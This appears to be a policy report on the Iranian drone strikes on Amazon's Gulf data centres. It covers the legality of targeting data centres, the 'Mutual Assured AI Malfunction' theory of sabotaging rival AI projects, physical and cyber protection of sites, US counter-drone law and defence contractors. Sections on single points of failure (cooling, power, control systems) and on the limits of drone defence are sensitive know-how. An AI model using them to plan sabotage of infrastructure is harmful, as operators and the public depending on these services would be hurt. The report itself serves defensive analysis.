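Amazon confirmed where the drones hit and what they damaged, but Iran's reasons are known only from its own statements, which differ. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, had attacked "to identify the role" of the data centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that it is unclear how bombing a building would reveal its role. Tech Policy Press reports that Iranian state media also argued that the sites were legitimate targets because the US military used AI hosted by Amazon, including Claude, to analyse intelligence and simulate wars.

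*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that Iran also wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies, use up their air defences and impose economic costs. Attacks on data centres could serve those aims even if no army used the centres.

It is uncertain whether Iran meant to hit Amazon's site in Bahrain. Amazon said a drone struck close to it, so the drone may have narrowly missed the site or been aimed at something else. BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* reports that the Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain facility because Amazon supported the US military. But Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* says a claim of this kind came days after Iran threatened American companies in the Gulf, so it may refer to a later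 attack. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, says Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in March and April. The claim is therefore weak evidence of the first drone's intended target, and Iran would also have had a reason to present an accident as a deliberate strike.

The threats soon extended to other firms. The Intercept (2026) reported on 20 March that infrastructure belonging to Microsoft, Google and others had been labelled "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", meaning it was suitable for attack. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities.

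US and Israeli forces may have attacked data centres too. SMEX cites civil society reports that they struck at least two in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. These strikes are much less certain than the damage in the Gulf, which the buildings' owner has described in detail.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which a state may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets a two-part test for military objectives. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but Just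 Security explains that the same definition binds them as customary law.

For a data centre, the first part usually depends on its use (what it does now) or its purpose (what its owner intends it to do). Storing military intelligence or running an army's AI would be enough, but a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces. Microsoft can own one building that helps an army and hundreds that do not, so Iran's threats against companies by name had little legal basis.

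The second part requires a concrete benefit to the attacker, so an attack that only might turn out to be useful does not qualify. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is unsure what a building does must treat it as civilian, though lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this duty. The attacker must decide before firing whether the building is a lawful target, so a strike meant to find out what a data centre was for would be unlawful.

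A strike on a military objective must also be proportionate. The attacker may not go ahead if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage it expects to cause would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage it expects to gain. Indirect deaths and injuries count if the attacker could foresee them, for example if patients might die because a hospital lost its records. Inconvenience doesn't count, and lawyers have not settled whether a loss of service without physical consequences ever does. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as using a cyber-attack instead of a bomb if that would achieve the same result with less harm.

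There is no public evidence that any army was using the sites Iran struck. US rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on Pentagon premises. However, the armed forces may run AI closer to the fighting to reduce delays, so Just Security does not rule out military use. It concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no present or expected military role. If they did have one, it finds that too little is public for a definitive judgement. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. That conclusion is more probable on the public evidence, because Iran has not shown that it knew of any military work in those buildings.

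### The rule applied to three sites

When a cloud region serves both banks and an army, the army's work can make the building that hosts it a military objective, but not every building in the region. The attacker has to know which building is doing that work, and cloud companies move work between buildings every day. If the army has copies elsewhere, destroying one building gives the attacker less advantage.

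States also disagree about whether damage to the banks' servers counts when judging if a strike is proportionate. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so they do not count damage to civilian equipment inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that damage does count. A strike that is proportionate under the American and Israeli view could therefore be excessive under the Red Cross's.

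**A cluster training an unreleased commercial model.** If the developer has no military customer, the cluster probably doesn't meet the first test, because the chance that an army will someday use the model is too speculative. A firm plan to give the model to the armed forces would make the cluster much easier to justify as a target. Proportionality might be a smaller obstacle here, since few people work in such a building and no bank depends on it. But these rules govern how states fight a war already under way. Outside a war, bombing the cluster would also have to comply with the United Nations Charter, which bans the use of force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack. A rival's progress in AI is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

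A classified government site that processes intelligence for a military campaign would almost certainly pass both tests during a war. Secrecy alone would not be enough, so a classified archive with no connection to the fighting could still be civilian. Separating military work from civilian work helps protect the public. South Korea, for example, keeps sensitive defence documents in a dedicated centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. But the same separation would make a government AI site a clearer target than a commercial one.

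### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think that threats against data centres could prevent a war over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument runs as follows:

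1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would also fear that it might lose control of the system.
3. They would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded. This is feasible because frontier AI depends on large, visible data centres and a fragile supply of chips.
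4. Each state would expect this and hold back from an all-out attempt.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a rival would begin by spying on an AI project, then interfere covertly with training, then carry out open cyber-attacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM the threat is to stop the project before it succeeds.

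Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that this may give a determined state little reason to stop, because abandoning the project costs about as much as having it sabotaged. Let V be the value of reaching superintelligence first, C the cost of a failed attempt, and q the chance that rivals wreck the project. Trying is worthwhile on average if

(1 − q) × V > q × C

If V is nine times C, a state should try unless its rivals have more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threats would be useful even against such a state, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that threats could slow a race, though that would achieve less than preventing one.

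### Seeing the project in time

A rival that wants to sabotage an AI project has to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and no single step may seem worth a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that outsiders must be able to observe dangerous progress and interrupt it before the project succeeds. David Abecassis warns that the last stage might take only days or weeks.

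Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at AI research that a large fleet of models conducts with no human involvement. They say most forecasts put superintelligence months or years after that point. They also argue that a red line can deter without being exact, and cite American generals who have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack without defining how destructive it would have to be.

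A rival would find it harder to discover that a company had crossed the line. Satellites can show how much power a data centre has, but not whether people are still directing the research inside it. A foreign government would need spies or hackers in the company, and the measures in RAND's highest security level are meant to keep them out. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney accepts this conflict and lists not implementing that level as one policy for people who favour MAIM. This would also make the weights easier to steal.

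Hendrycks and Khoja would prefer states eventually to rely on agreed inspections and location checks on chips. These could show what a site was doing without exposing it to theft. That would be much better, but two governments that trust each other so little might never agree to it.

### Escalation

A Chinese attack on a data centre in Indiana would be an attack on the United States. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack. China's leaders might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller danger than nuclear war, and choose not to attack. If American leaders expected this, the threat of a Chinese attack would not restrain them.

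Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts their theory. They see an attempt at total dominance as the real aggression and a threat to stop it as self-defence. They believe small, early acts of sabotage would give both sides time to negotiate. They are right that frightened governments might attack anyway, but this does not show that openly planning for such attacks would make them rarer.

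States may also lose their options short of bombing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Dispersed computing

Wildeford and Delaney think a developer could escape sabotage by training across many sites or moving underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that current data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would take so long that a developer could fall behind its competitors.

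A training run can survive the bombing of a data centre if the developer has saved a checkpoint elsewhere. Suppose a run uses five equal sites and has four months left. If an enemy destroys one site and the other four can take over its share, the run will take five months instead. Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays American AI by at least six months. To cause that delay, the enemy would have to destroy three of the five sites, which would stretch the remaining four months to ten. Spreading a run across several sites would therefore force an attacker to mount a much larger and more provocative operation, though it would not make the developer safe.

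Delaney's overall estimate is that MAIM has about a 25 per cent chance of working as a description of what states will do. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay the American project by six months or more, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

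If each of his estimates were ten percentage points higher, the answer would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but the calculation shows why it is hard to be confident in a theory that needs all three to be true.

### How the Gulf strikes bear on the theory

The strikes support the assumption that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. Two direct hits and at least one near miss caused disruption that Amazon had not fully resolved more than six months later. The strikes also show that a state at war will attack an American company's computing sites, even in countries that had not joined the attack on that state.

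Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence about deterrence between great powers. Iran hit ordinary cloud services, and nobody has shown that it was trying to stop a frontier training project. It was already at war and did not have to judge how close a rival was to superintelligence. The Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons, so attacking them carried less risk than attacking American or Chinese soil would. The strikes also did not test whether a threat alone can make a government slow its AI development.

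The Emirati reaction is harder to reconcile with MAIM. Reuters reports that the government is considering whether to disperse a planned AI campus and put parts of it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The Emirates have an obvious defensive reason to protect the campus this way, but a site that can survive Iranian drones will also be harder for anyone else to sabotage.

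Other strategists favour this kind of protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain from attacking it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a national deterrence strategy in which the government would threaten sanctions and other penalties for stealing weights or attacking AI infrastructure.

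Amazon's experience partly supports the case for resilience. Most of its customers in Bahrain had moved elsewhere before the region failed in April, so they could keep operating. A developer that needed a whole campus for one training run would have far fewer sites to move to.

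## Protecting a data-centre site

A developer that keeps a whole training run on one campus has to protect the chips as well as the electricity, cooling, network links, control systems and staff they depend on. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, and other companies usually supply the water and electricity.

### What can stop a whole site

Most sites draw electricity from the grid through a nearby substation. If the supply fails, batteries power the site for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the site can then run for as long as it has fuel. Without that backup, losing the substation would stop every chip.

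A cooling failure leaves less time. When the pumps stop, the liquid already beside the chips has to absorb their heat, and it warms by ΔT degrees in

t = m × c × ΔT / P

seconds. Here m is the mass of liquid, c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, and P is the power the chips draw. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and holds 50 kilograms of water that can safely warm by 30 degrees. Water needs 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree, so the operator has about 52 seconds. Water elsewhere in the pipes adds some time, and chips switch themselves off before they melt, but the work still stops.

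A hacker can cause the same failure without touching the pumps. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), the former White House cyber official Anthony Ferrante warns that someone who took over the cooling, fire-suppression or door controls could in effect shut down all the computers. The utilities that supply a site may also be a weak point. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington research group, says large data centres can use five million gallons of water a day, often from small utilities with few IT staff. In 2023, hackers linked to Iran forced a Pennsylvania water authority to switch to manual operation. A Chinese group spent ten months inside the network of a Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and water. Both attacks show that foreign states can get into the kind of system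 a data centre depends on, though neither stopped a data centre.

Cutting the fibre cables does less damage. Customers lose the service and a training run spread over several sites would stall, but a run contained in one building can continue.

Staff can damage anything they can reach, and the American Security Project notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. One answer is to let fewer people in. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a site designed to withstand state attackers by leaving out every feature it can do without. The site has very few staff, restricted deliveries, fixed software and no network connection. Because the design allows for interruptions and delays, it would suit some research but not a service that customers expect to use at any hour.

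### Location, distance and walls

A site's location determines which attackers can easily reach it. A campus in Indiana is out of range of drones launched from Iran, but not of a drone launched from a nearby van. Companies have limited choice of location because they have to build where they can get power. The American Security Project calls power the biggest constraint on construction and estimates that 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

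Open ground around the building protects it from vehicle bombs. For a given blast pressure, the necessary distance R grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight W:

R = Z × W^(1/3)

where Z depends on how much pressure the building can withstand. If a wall can survive 50 kilograms of explosive at 30 metres, it needs 60 metres to survive 400 kilograms. Fences and barriers can keep a lorry that far away, but a drone simply flies over them.

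A thick concrete roof could protect the chips from a small drone. The cooling units are harder to protect because they have to release heat into the open air. Walls around them and the generators can stop bullets, fragments and people on foot. This is useful because protesters have attacked generators and other outdoor power equipment with homemade explosives, according to the American Security Project. The walls would do little against a direct hit from above, and even a strong roof would not reliably stop a large missile or bomb.

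### Duplicated equipment and spare capacity

Engineers use N for the amount of equipment a site needs at full load. If a site needs ten cooling units, an N+1 design has eleven and a 2N design has twenty. N+1 is enough when one unit breaks down, but not when an explosion destroys two. A 2N site can lose half its units and keep running if the two sets are far enough apart and have separate pipes and controls. If both sets use the same control software, a hacker who finds one flaw may be able to stop both.

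The American Security Project says a fully fault-tolerant site would duplicate the AI hardware too. For a campus like New Carlisle, that could mean spending tens of billions of dollars on idle chips. Duplicating the power and cooling is much easier to justify, because a developer that loses chips can restart training elsewhere from a checkpoint.

Of these measures, only spare capacity at another site still helps after an enemy has destroyed the building. But companies have had few chances to practise switching between sites, according to Bloomberg Government. The American Security Project says about 1 per cent of data-centre space is available, so a developer can't count on renting a replacement after an attack. It would do better to decide in advance which of its own experiments or services to pause, so that it can use their chips for the important work.

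### Detecting and stopping drones

Radar can detect a drone at night or at long range, though a bird can look similar on radar. Cameras help identify what the radar has found, and microphones can pick up a nearby motor. Radio receivers can locate many commercial drones from their signals, but they miss a drone that flies a stored route without transmitting.

If a radar detects a drone five kilometres away and the drone flies at 50 metres a second, the site has 100 seconds of warning. That is enough to get staff away from the outer walls, but police are unlikely to arrive in time.

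A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses for control or navigation. A hobby drone that loses contact with its pilot will often land or fly home. Jamming the control link has no effect on a weapon that follows a stored route, and jamming satellite navigation may only make it less accurate. Defenders can also take over a drone's controls, catch it in a net or shoot it down. Falling debris can hurt people or damage the site, and a jammer can disrupt other people's communications.

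Military air defence combines long-range radar with aircraft, guns and missiles, and is the only measure here that can stop a cruise or ballistic missile in flight. It is most vulnerable to large attacks, because the small chance of missing each weapon adds up, as the chance of success does with repeated attempts to steal weights. If a defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone, an attack by 20 drones has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

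### Who may jam or shoot down a drone

Anyone who disables a drone over the United States may be committing several federal crimes. Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that shooting one down may break the laws against destroying aircraft. Jamming can violate laws that protect communications and satellites, and taking over the controls can violate the main anti-hacking law. Congress has exempted particular agencies from these laws:

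| Who | What they may protect | May contractors take part? | Power expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and Homeland Security Departments | The public, and certain high-risk sites | Yes, in federal security work | September 2031 |
| Trained state and local police | People, facilities and critical infrastructure | No | December 2031 |
| Pentagon | Certain military sites and missions | Yes, after training | December 2030 |
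| Energy Department | Nuclear-security sites | Not stated | Not stated |
| Owner of a private data centre | Nothing, by these methods | No | – |

Congress added the police to this list on 18 December 2025, through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The same act widened the powers of the Justice and Homeland Security Departments. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, the departments may now disable a drone when necessary to enforce the law or protect the public, as well as to guard listed sites.

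For most private data centres, the police are the most likely source of help against drones. DHS's *6 CFR Part 124*, the July 2026 rule that puts the police powers into effect, lets a senior official in the police agency decide whether a property qualifies. An operator therefore doesn't need a federal designation before asking for protection. The officer who operates the jammer must have passed an FBI course, hold a drone pilot's certificate, and judge on the spot that the drone is a credible threat. The rule forbids agencies from outsourcing the job to a contractor as a managed service.

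Critical infrastructure sites can have a standing police plan for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service, but by 1 July 2026 the FBI had trained only 61 officers, from 46 agencies, to carry one out. Keeping one officer on duty at a site around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about five officers once leave and sickness are included. The 61 officers could therefore have covered 12 sites if they had done nothing else, while Epoch AI lists 99 large AI data centres. The FBI has presumably trained more officers since then, but police also have to protect stadiums, prisons and airports.

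The legality of police jamming is also unsettled. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone from deliberately interfering with licensed radio communications, and the SAFER SKIES Act does not list it among the laws police may disregard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, ruled in July that police in the federal programme share the federal government's immunity. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has challenged that ruling, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that the FCC cannot grant an exemption that Congress left out, and that police are acting for themselves rather than for the federal government.

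CTIA has a good point about the list, but the act also expressly lets police interfere with the radio signals that control a drone. That power would mean little if section 333 still made jamming illegal, so a court could reasonably side with the police. The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) gave police permission to transmit for 180 days from 2 July. It would end around 29 December unless renewed or replaced.

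### What an operator may do alone

An operator can watch for drones without any of these special powers. The July rule does not cover detection by radar, camera or microphone, and a contractor may provide such detection, though a radar may need a radio licence. Using equipment that intercepts the signals between a drone and its pilot is legally riskier, because it may break the wiretapping laws.

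The operator can also ask for a flight restriction. According to the law firm Venable (2026), a private company currently needs a government body to sponsor its request. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, has proposed letting sites in sixteen sectors apply directly (FAA, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*, 2026). A restriction would keep away some innocent pilots, but it won't stop an attacker. Under the July rule, police may also treat a flight through restricted airspace as a sign that a drone is a threat.

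A bill from Republican senator Tom Cotton, described in CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*, would go further by letting trained private guards disable drones at sites that the Department of Homeland Security considers high-risk. The minimum list of these sites covers nuclear plants, major substations and grid control centres, so data centres would be covered only if the department added them.

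The SAFER SKIES Act requires the attorney general to report to Congress by 18 December 2026 on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure. If they cannot, the report must recommend how to extend their counter-drone powers to the infrastructure's owners. The strongest reason to extend them is that guards are already on site when a drone appears, and police usually aren't. But this would also give many more people jammers, and a mistake could disrupt phones or endanger other aircraft. A trial at a few remote sites would be sensible.

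### What protection costs

Joe Dominguez, who runs the power company Constellation, asks in Axios' *Future of Defense* (2026) who would insure a $20 billion data centre in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy. One small drone would be more likely to damage a site of that size than destroy it.

Cotton's bill would provide $250 million over five years for counter-drone equipment, or about $2.5 million per site if split evenly among 99 sites. The per-site figure is a possible budget rather than the price of a particular system. The interceptor price below is an assumption, close to the figure usually given for a modern Patriot missile.

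| Item | Cost | Number that $20 billion would buy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small attack drone | $5,000 | 4 million |
| Counter-drone equipment for one site | $2.5 million | 8,000 |
| Missile interceptor | $4 million | 5,000 |

Spending $2.5 million to protect a $20 billion site is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the site by more than one in 8,000. A large operator can therefore easily afford detection, but detection prevents damage only if someone can act on the warning.

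Shooting down 100 cheap drones with one interceptor missile each would cost the defender $400 million, while the drones would cost the attacker $500,000. Defenders would do better to use jammers, guns or cheap interceptor drones where they work, and save the missiles for use against larger weapons.

The interceptors' $400 million price is only 2 per cent of the cost of the site, so it is not the main reason that missile defence falls to the state. The operator would also need launchers, powerful radars, crews on duty at all hours and satellite early warning. It would have to decide within minutes whether an approaching object was a missile or an airliner, and it has no legal authority to fire. Armies need the same interceptors, and Axios reports concern about American stocks and production during the war with Iran. A state can also place one battery where it protects a city, an airport and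 several data centres, so it gets more from each missile than a single company would.

The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in cyber and physical protection across the country would cost another $2 billion by 2030. The estimate relies on a property adviser's guide to construction costs, so it is a weak basis for a budget.

### Building on government land

A military base or nuclear site already has fences, armed guards and controlled entrances. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Army also has plans for data centres, and Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) reports more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment in them on military land.

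Government land does not automatically bring protection from drones. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon's powers can cover closed property that it owns, leases or operates, but the defence secretary must first certify each site as critical to national defence. The Energy Department's narrower powers, set out in *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, cover weapons laboratories and factories, and facilities that belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration or work for it under contract. A commercial data centre at Paducah, a former uranium-enrichment plant, would probably not qualify without a link to that agency, so it would be prudent for a company to settle this before signing a lease.

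According to Newsmax, the House passed a measure in July 2026 that would bar companies leasing military land from using certain foreign-made circuit boards and chips. The Army warned that this could endanger the planned investment. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that a separate House spending bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases. The restriction on parts would make construction harder, but it addresses a real danger, because guards can't detect a compromised component inside a server.

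Being on a military base could make a data centre less safe in a war. Nearby runways and command posts may be lawful targets, and an attack on them could damage the data centre even if it was not the target. Commercial work does not become military just because it happens on military land, but an enemy would find it easier to believe, or to claim, that the building was doing military work.

In peacetime, a data centre in the United States is less likely to face foreign missiles than spies, saboteurs and people with small drones, and a military base is well suited to keeping them out. This makes a base a good place for classified work or an unreleased model that a rival would badly want. An ordinary customer-facing service gains less from being on a base, and may be safer spread across several commercial sites.

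### A separate critical-infrastructure sector

The US government recognises sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and communications, and assigns each a lead agency. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the seventeenth, under CISA. It argues that no agency is now clearly responsible for studying threats to them, working with their owners and leading the response to an attack. Owners also largely choose their own standards for cyber and physical security. The project wants the government to set minimum standards and owners to report serious incidents.

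The main argument against a new sector is that data centres already fit into the existing sixteen, which include information technology, led by CISA. Data-centre companies also share warnings through that sector's information-sharing group, whose members were in regular contact with the FBI in Northern Virginia, according to Bloomberg Government. A seventeenth sector would have the same lead agency and might add to rules that the American Security Project itself calls disjointed and overlapping. As of April 2026, the Trump administration had not signalled that it wanted new security requirements for data centres.

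CISA's resources may matter more than the number of sectors. Bloomberg Government reports that the agency had planned to study how data-centre failures could spread to hospitals and other services, but stopped during a partial government shutdown. A new sector would not have kept that work going, though it might make AI sites a higher priority and give companies one office to call, a modest improvement. Congress could require incident reports and basic security without creating a sector, and either way it would have to pay for staff to check compliance.

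## What defence contractors can supply

Whatever Congress decides, data centre owners have to buy most of their protection from private firms. Defence contractors could supply five services, but in each they compete with cloud companies, security specialists or the AI developers themselves.

| Service | Defence contractors | Other sellers | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-drone and perimeter defence | Anduril, CACI, Leidos, BAE Systems | DroneShield, Echodyne, Salute | Specialists for fences and detection, defence firms for large interception systems |
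| Classified facilities | Leidos | Amazon, CoreWeave | Cloud companies for the computing, defence firms for accreditation |
| Cleared staff and insider-threat programmes | Booz Allen, Leidos, CACI | Guard companies, developers' own recruits | Defence firms, mainly for government work |
| Defence against state hackers | Booz Allen, Leidos | Irregular, AI developers | Neither side clearly |
| Portable computing | Anduril | Armada, Amazon | Defence firms |

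### Fences, sensors and interceptors

Defence contractors have no obvious advantage in securing the grounds of a data centre, which is ordinary commercial security work. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* cites an estimate from IronSite, a security company whose customers include Amazon, that fencing, gatehouses, vehicle barriers and similar work cost $5 million to $20 million, even at smaller sites. Salute, which according to Bloomberg Government serves 80 per cent of the world's data-centre operators, supplies guards and equipment from the start of construction.

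Specialists also sell drone detection. DroneShield and Dedrone offer complete systems, and Echodyne makes radars for several such firms. Industry executives told Forbes that a counter-drone system costs from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the "low millions", depending on the size and importance of the site.

Defence contractors matter more for disabling drones, because in the United States the customer is a government agency. FedScoop's *DHS begins $1.5B spending spree on drone defense* reports that Anduril, Booz Allen, Leidos, BAE Systems and CACI won places on a Department of Homeland Security contract, alongside specialists such as Fortem and D-Fend. The department wants equipment that can detect a drone at least two kilometres away, track at least three at once, and stop one at least 500 metres away. If a drone approached at 50 metres a second, a system that only just met this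 standard would have to wait 30 seconds after detecting it, and would then have 10 seconds to stop it. That might be enough against one or two small drones, but a group of four could overwhelm the system, which can track only three.

Private owners have more freedom to buy interceptors for sites abroad. In October, Aviation Week's *U.S. Commercial Firm Orders Drones To Defend Overseas Infrastructure* (2026) reported that an American company had ordered a $20 million counter-drone system for its oil and gas site in the Middle East, citing an executive at Powerus, the seller. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) reports that Impact Drones, a San Francisco start-up, has announced interceptor drones for data centres, airports and power grids. Unless the law changes, the company will have to find its first customers overseas or among authorised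 agencies.

### The task force's contract of May 2026

Joint Interagency Task Force 401 coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone buying across the armed forces. On 19 May 2026 it announced a three-year contract with Perennial Autonomy, worth up to $500 million. The contract covers Bumblebee quadcopters, Hornet strike drones and Merops interceptors, which are cheap drones that attack other drones in the air (Scher, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*). American forces in the Middle East were already using all three. The systems find and follow targets with cameras and radio sensors, while soldiers decide whether to use lethal force.

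The $500 million is a ceiling. Under this type of contract, the Pentagon commits to buying a small minimum and then orders what it needs, so the final bill could be far lower. The contract's stated purpose is to protect troops and the ships, aircraft and bases they fight from. Scher, the task force's spokesman, also mentions "critical infrastructure" in general terms, but the contract is for military needs and doesn't cover private data centres.

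Later awards followed the same pattern. ExecutiveGov's *DroneSec Lands DOW JIATF-401 UxS Threat Intel Contract* describes a second $500 million deal, with CACI, and ten Army contracts in September worth up to $4.15 billion together. The Army contracts are for Domestic Shield, a programme to protect important defence sites inside the United States. Williams (2026), in *Army awards counterdrone contracts worth more than $4B*, adds that their total could rise to $7 billion. One order under the programme, for equipment to protect the Air Force's Global Strike Command, came to $80.5 million. These orders may eventually make the equipment cheaper for private buyers, but in the meantime those buyers may have to wait behind the armed forces.

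### Accredited buildings and cleared staff

American agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, which are rooms or buildings that the government has inspected and approved. Leidos and CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, plan to offer AI computing inside data centres of this kind. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*, CoreWeave provides the chips, storage, networks and the software that runs them. Leidos helps get the system accredited, connects it to the agencies' own data and handles cyber operations.

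This division reflects each side's strengths. Cloud companies know how to run tens of thousands of chips, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already sells services for several levels of classification. Defence firms know the approval process and the agencies, but they face competition from start-ups that help officials use commercial models on secret data. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of one such start-up, Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that this was "probably a $2 billion market right now".

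A government agency has to sponsor a building's accreditation, and it normally does so because the building will hold government secrets. Neither kind of company can therefore get a building accredited on its own to guard a developer's commercial weights. A contractor could still build the same shielded rooms and controlled entrances for a private customer. This may be the most useful thing defence firms can offer a developer that wants to reach SL5, because few other firms have built them.

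Security clearances have a similar limit. Booz Allen, Leidos and CACI employ many people whom the government has investigated more thoroughly than a private company could. But the government vets them for its own work, and a contractor can't order extra investigations for a commercial client. Developers can also recruit such people directly. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA and Cyber Command, to its board and safety and security committee (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, came from Palantir, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*.

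Contractors have a mixed record of preventing insider theft. Edward Snowden was working for Booz Allen in 2013 when he copied a large number of NSA documents and gave them to journalists. Three years later the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen employee with a clearance, and seized devices holding roughly 50 terabytes of data, many times the size of a frontier model's weights. Vetting lowers the risk that an employee will steal the weights, but the developer still needs two-person control and software that cannot copy them.

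### Defence against state hackers

Companies such as Booz Allen and Leidos have worked for years inside the networks that foreign states most want to enter. Their staff have probably seen attacks that never became public. This experience is hard to buy elsewhere, but much of what they learned is classified, so the companies cannot use those details for a private client without the government's permission.

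Start-ups can hire people with similar backgrounds and concentrate on AI. Dan Lahav, chief executive of one such start-up, Irregular, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes. The developers also have an advantage because their models are good at finding software flaws. OpenAI's Daybreak programme uses its models to help other organisations repair their systems, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*. Leidos has its own tool, Parcata, which finds and fixes flaws without human help.

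A developer would do best to combine these suppliers. It can search its own code with its best model before anyone outside gets access to that model. It then needs outsiders to attack the whole system, including the building and staff, since employees may overlook weaknesses they are used to. Defence contractors are well suited to this work, especially if the government lets them imitate the methods of a particular foreign agency.

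### Portable data centres

Defence firms have a clearer advantage in computers that soldiers can carry to the front. Anduril's Menace-I can run AI near the fighting when links to a distant data centre are slow or jammed. DefenseScoop lists work aboard ships and rapid analysis of flight data among the system's near-term uses. Menace-I includes hardware from Amazon, which has named Anduril its preferred supplier of such systems for defence customers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Anduril Selected as AWS Preferred Edge Provider for Defense*. Booz Allen's cyber tools also run on Menace, according to an announcement carried by ASDNews in May 2026. The start-up Armada makes a competing product, a portable data centre called the Galleon, which the US Navy has used aboard a warship.

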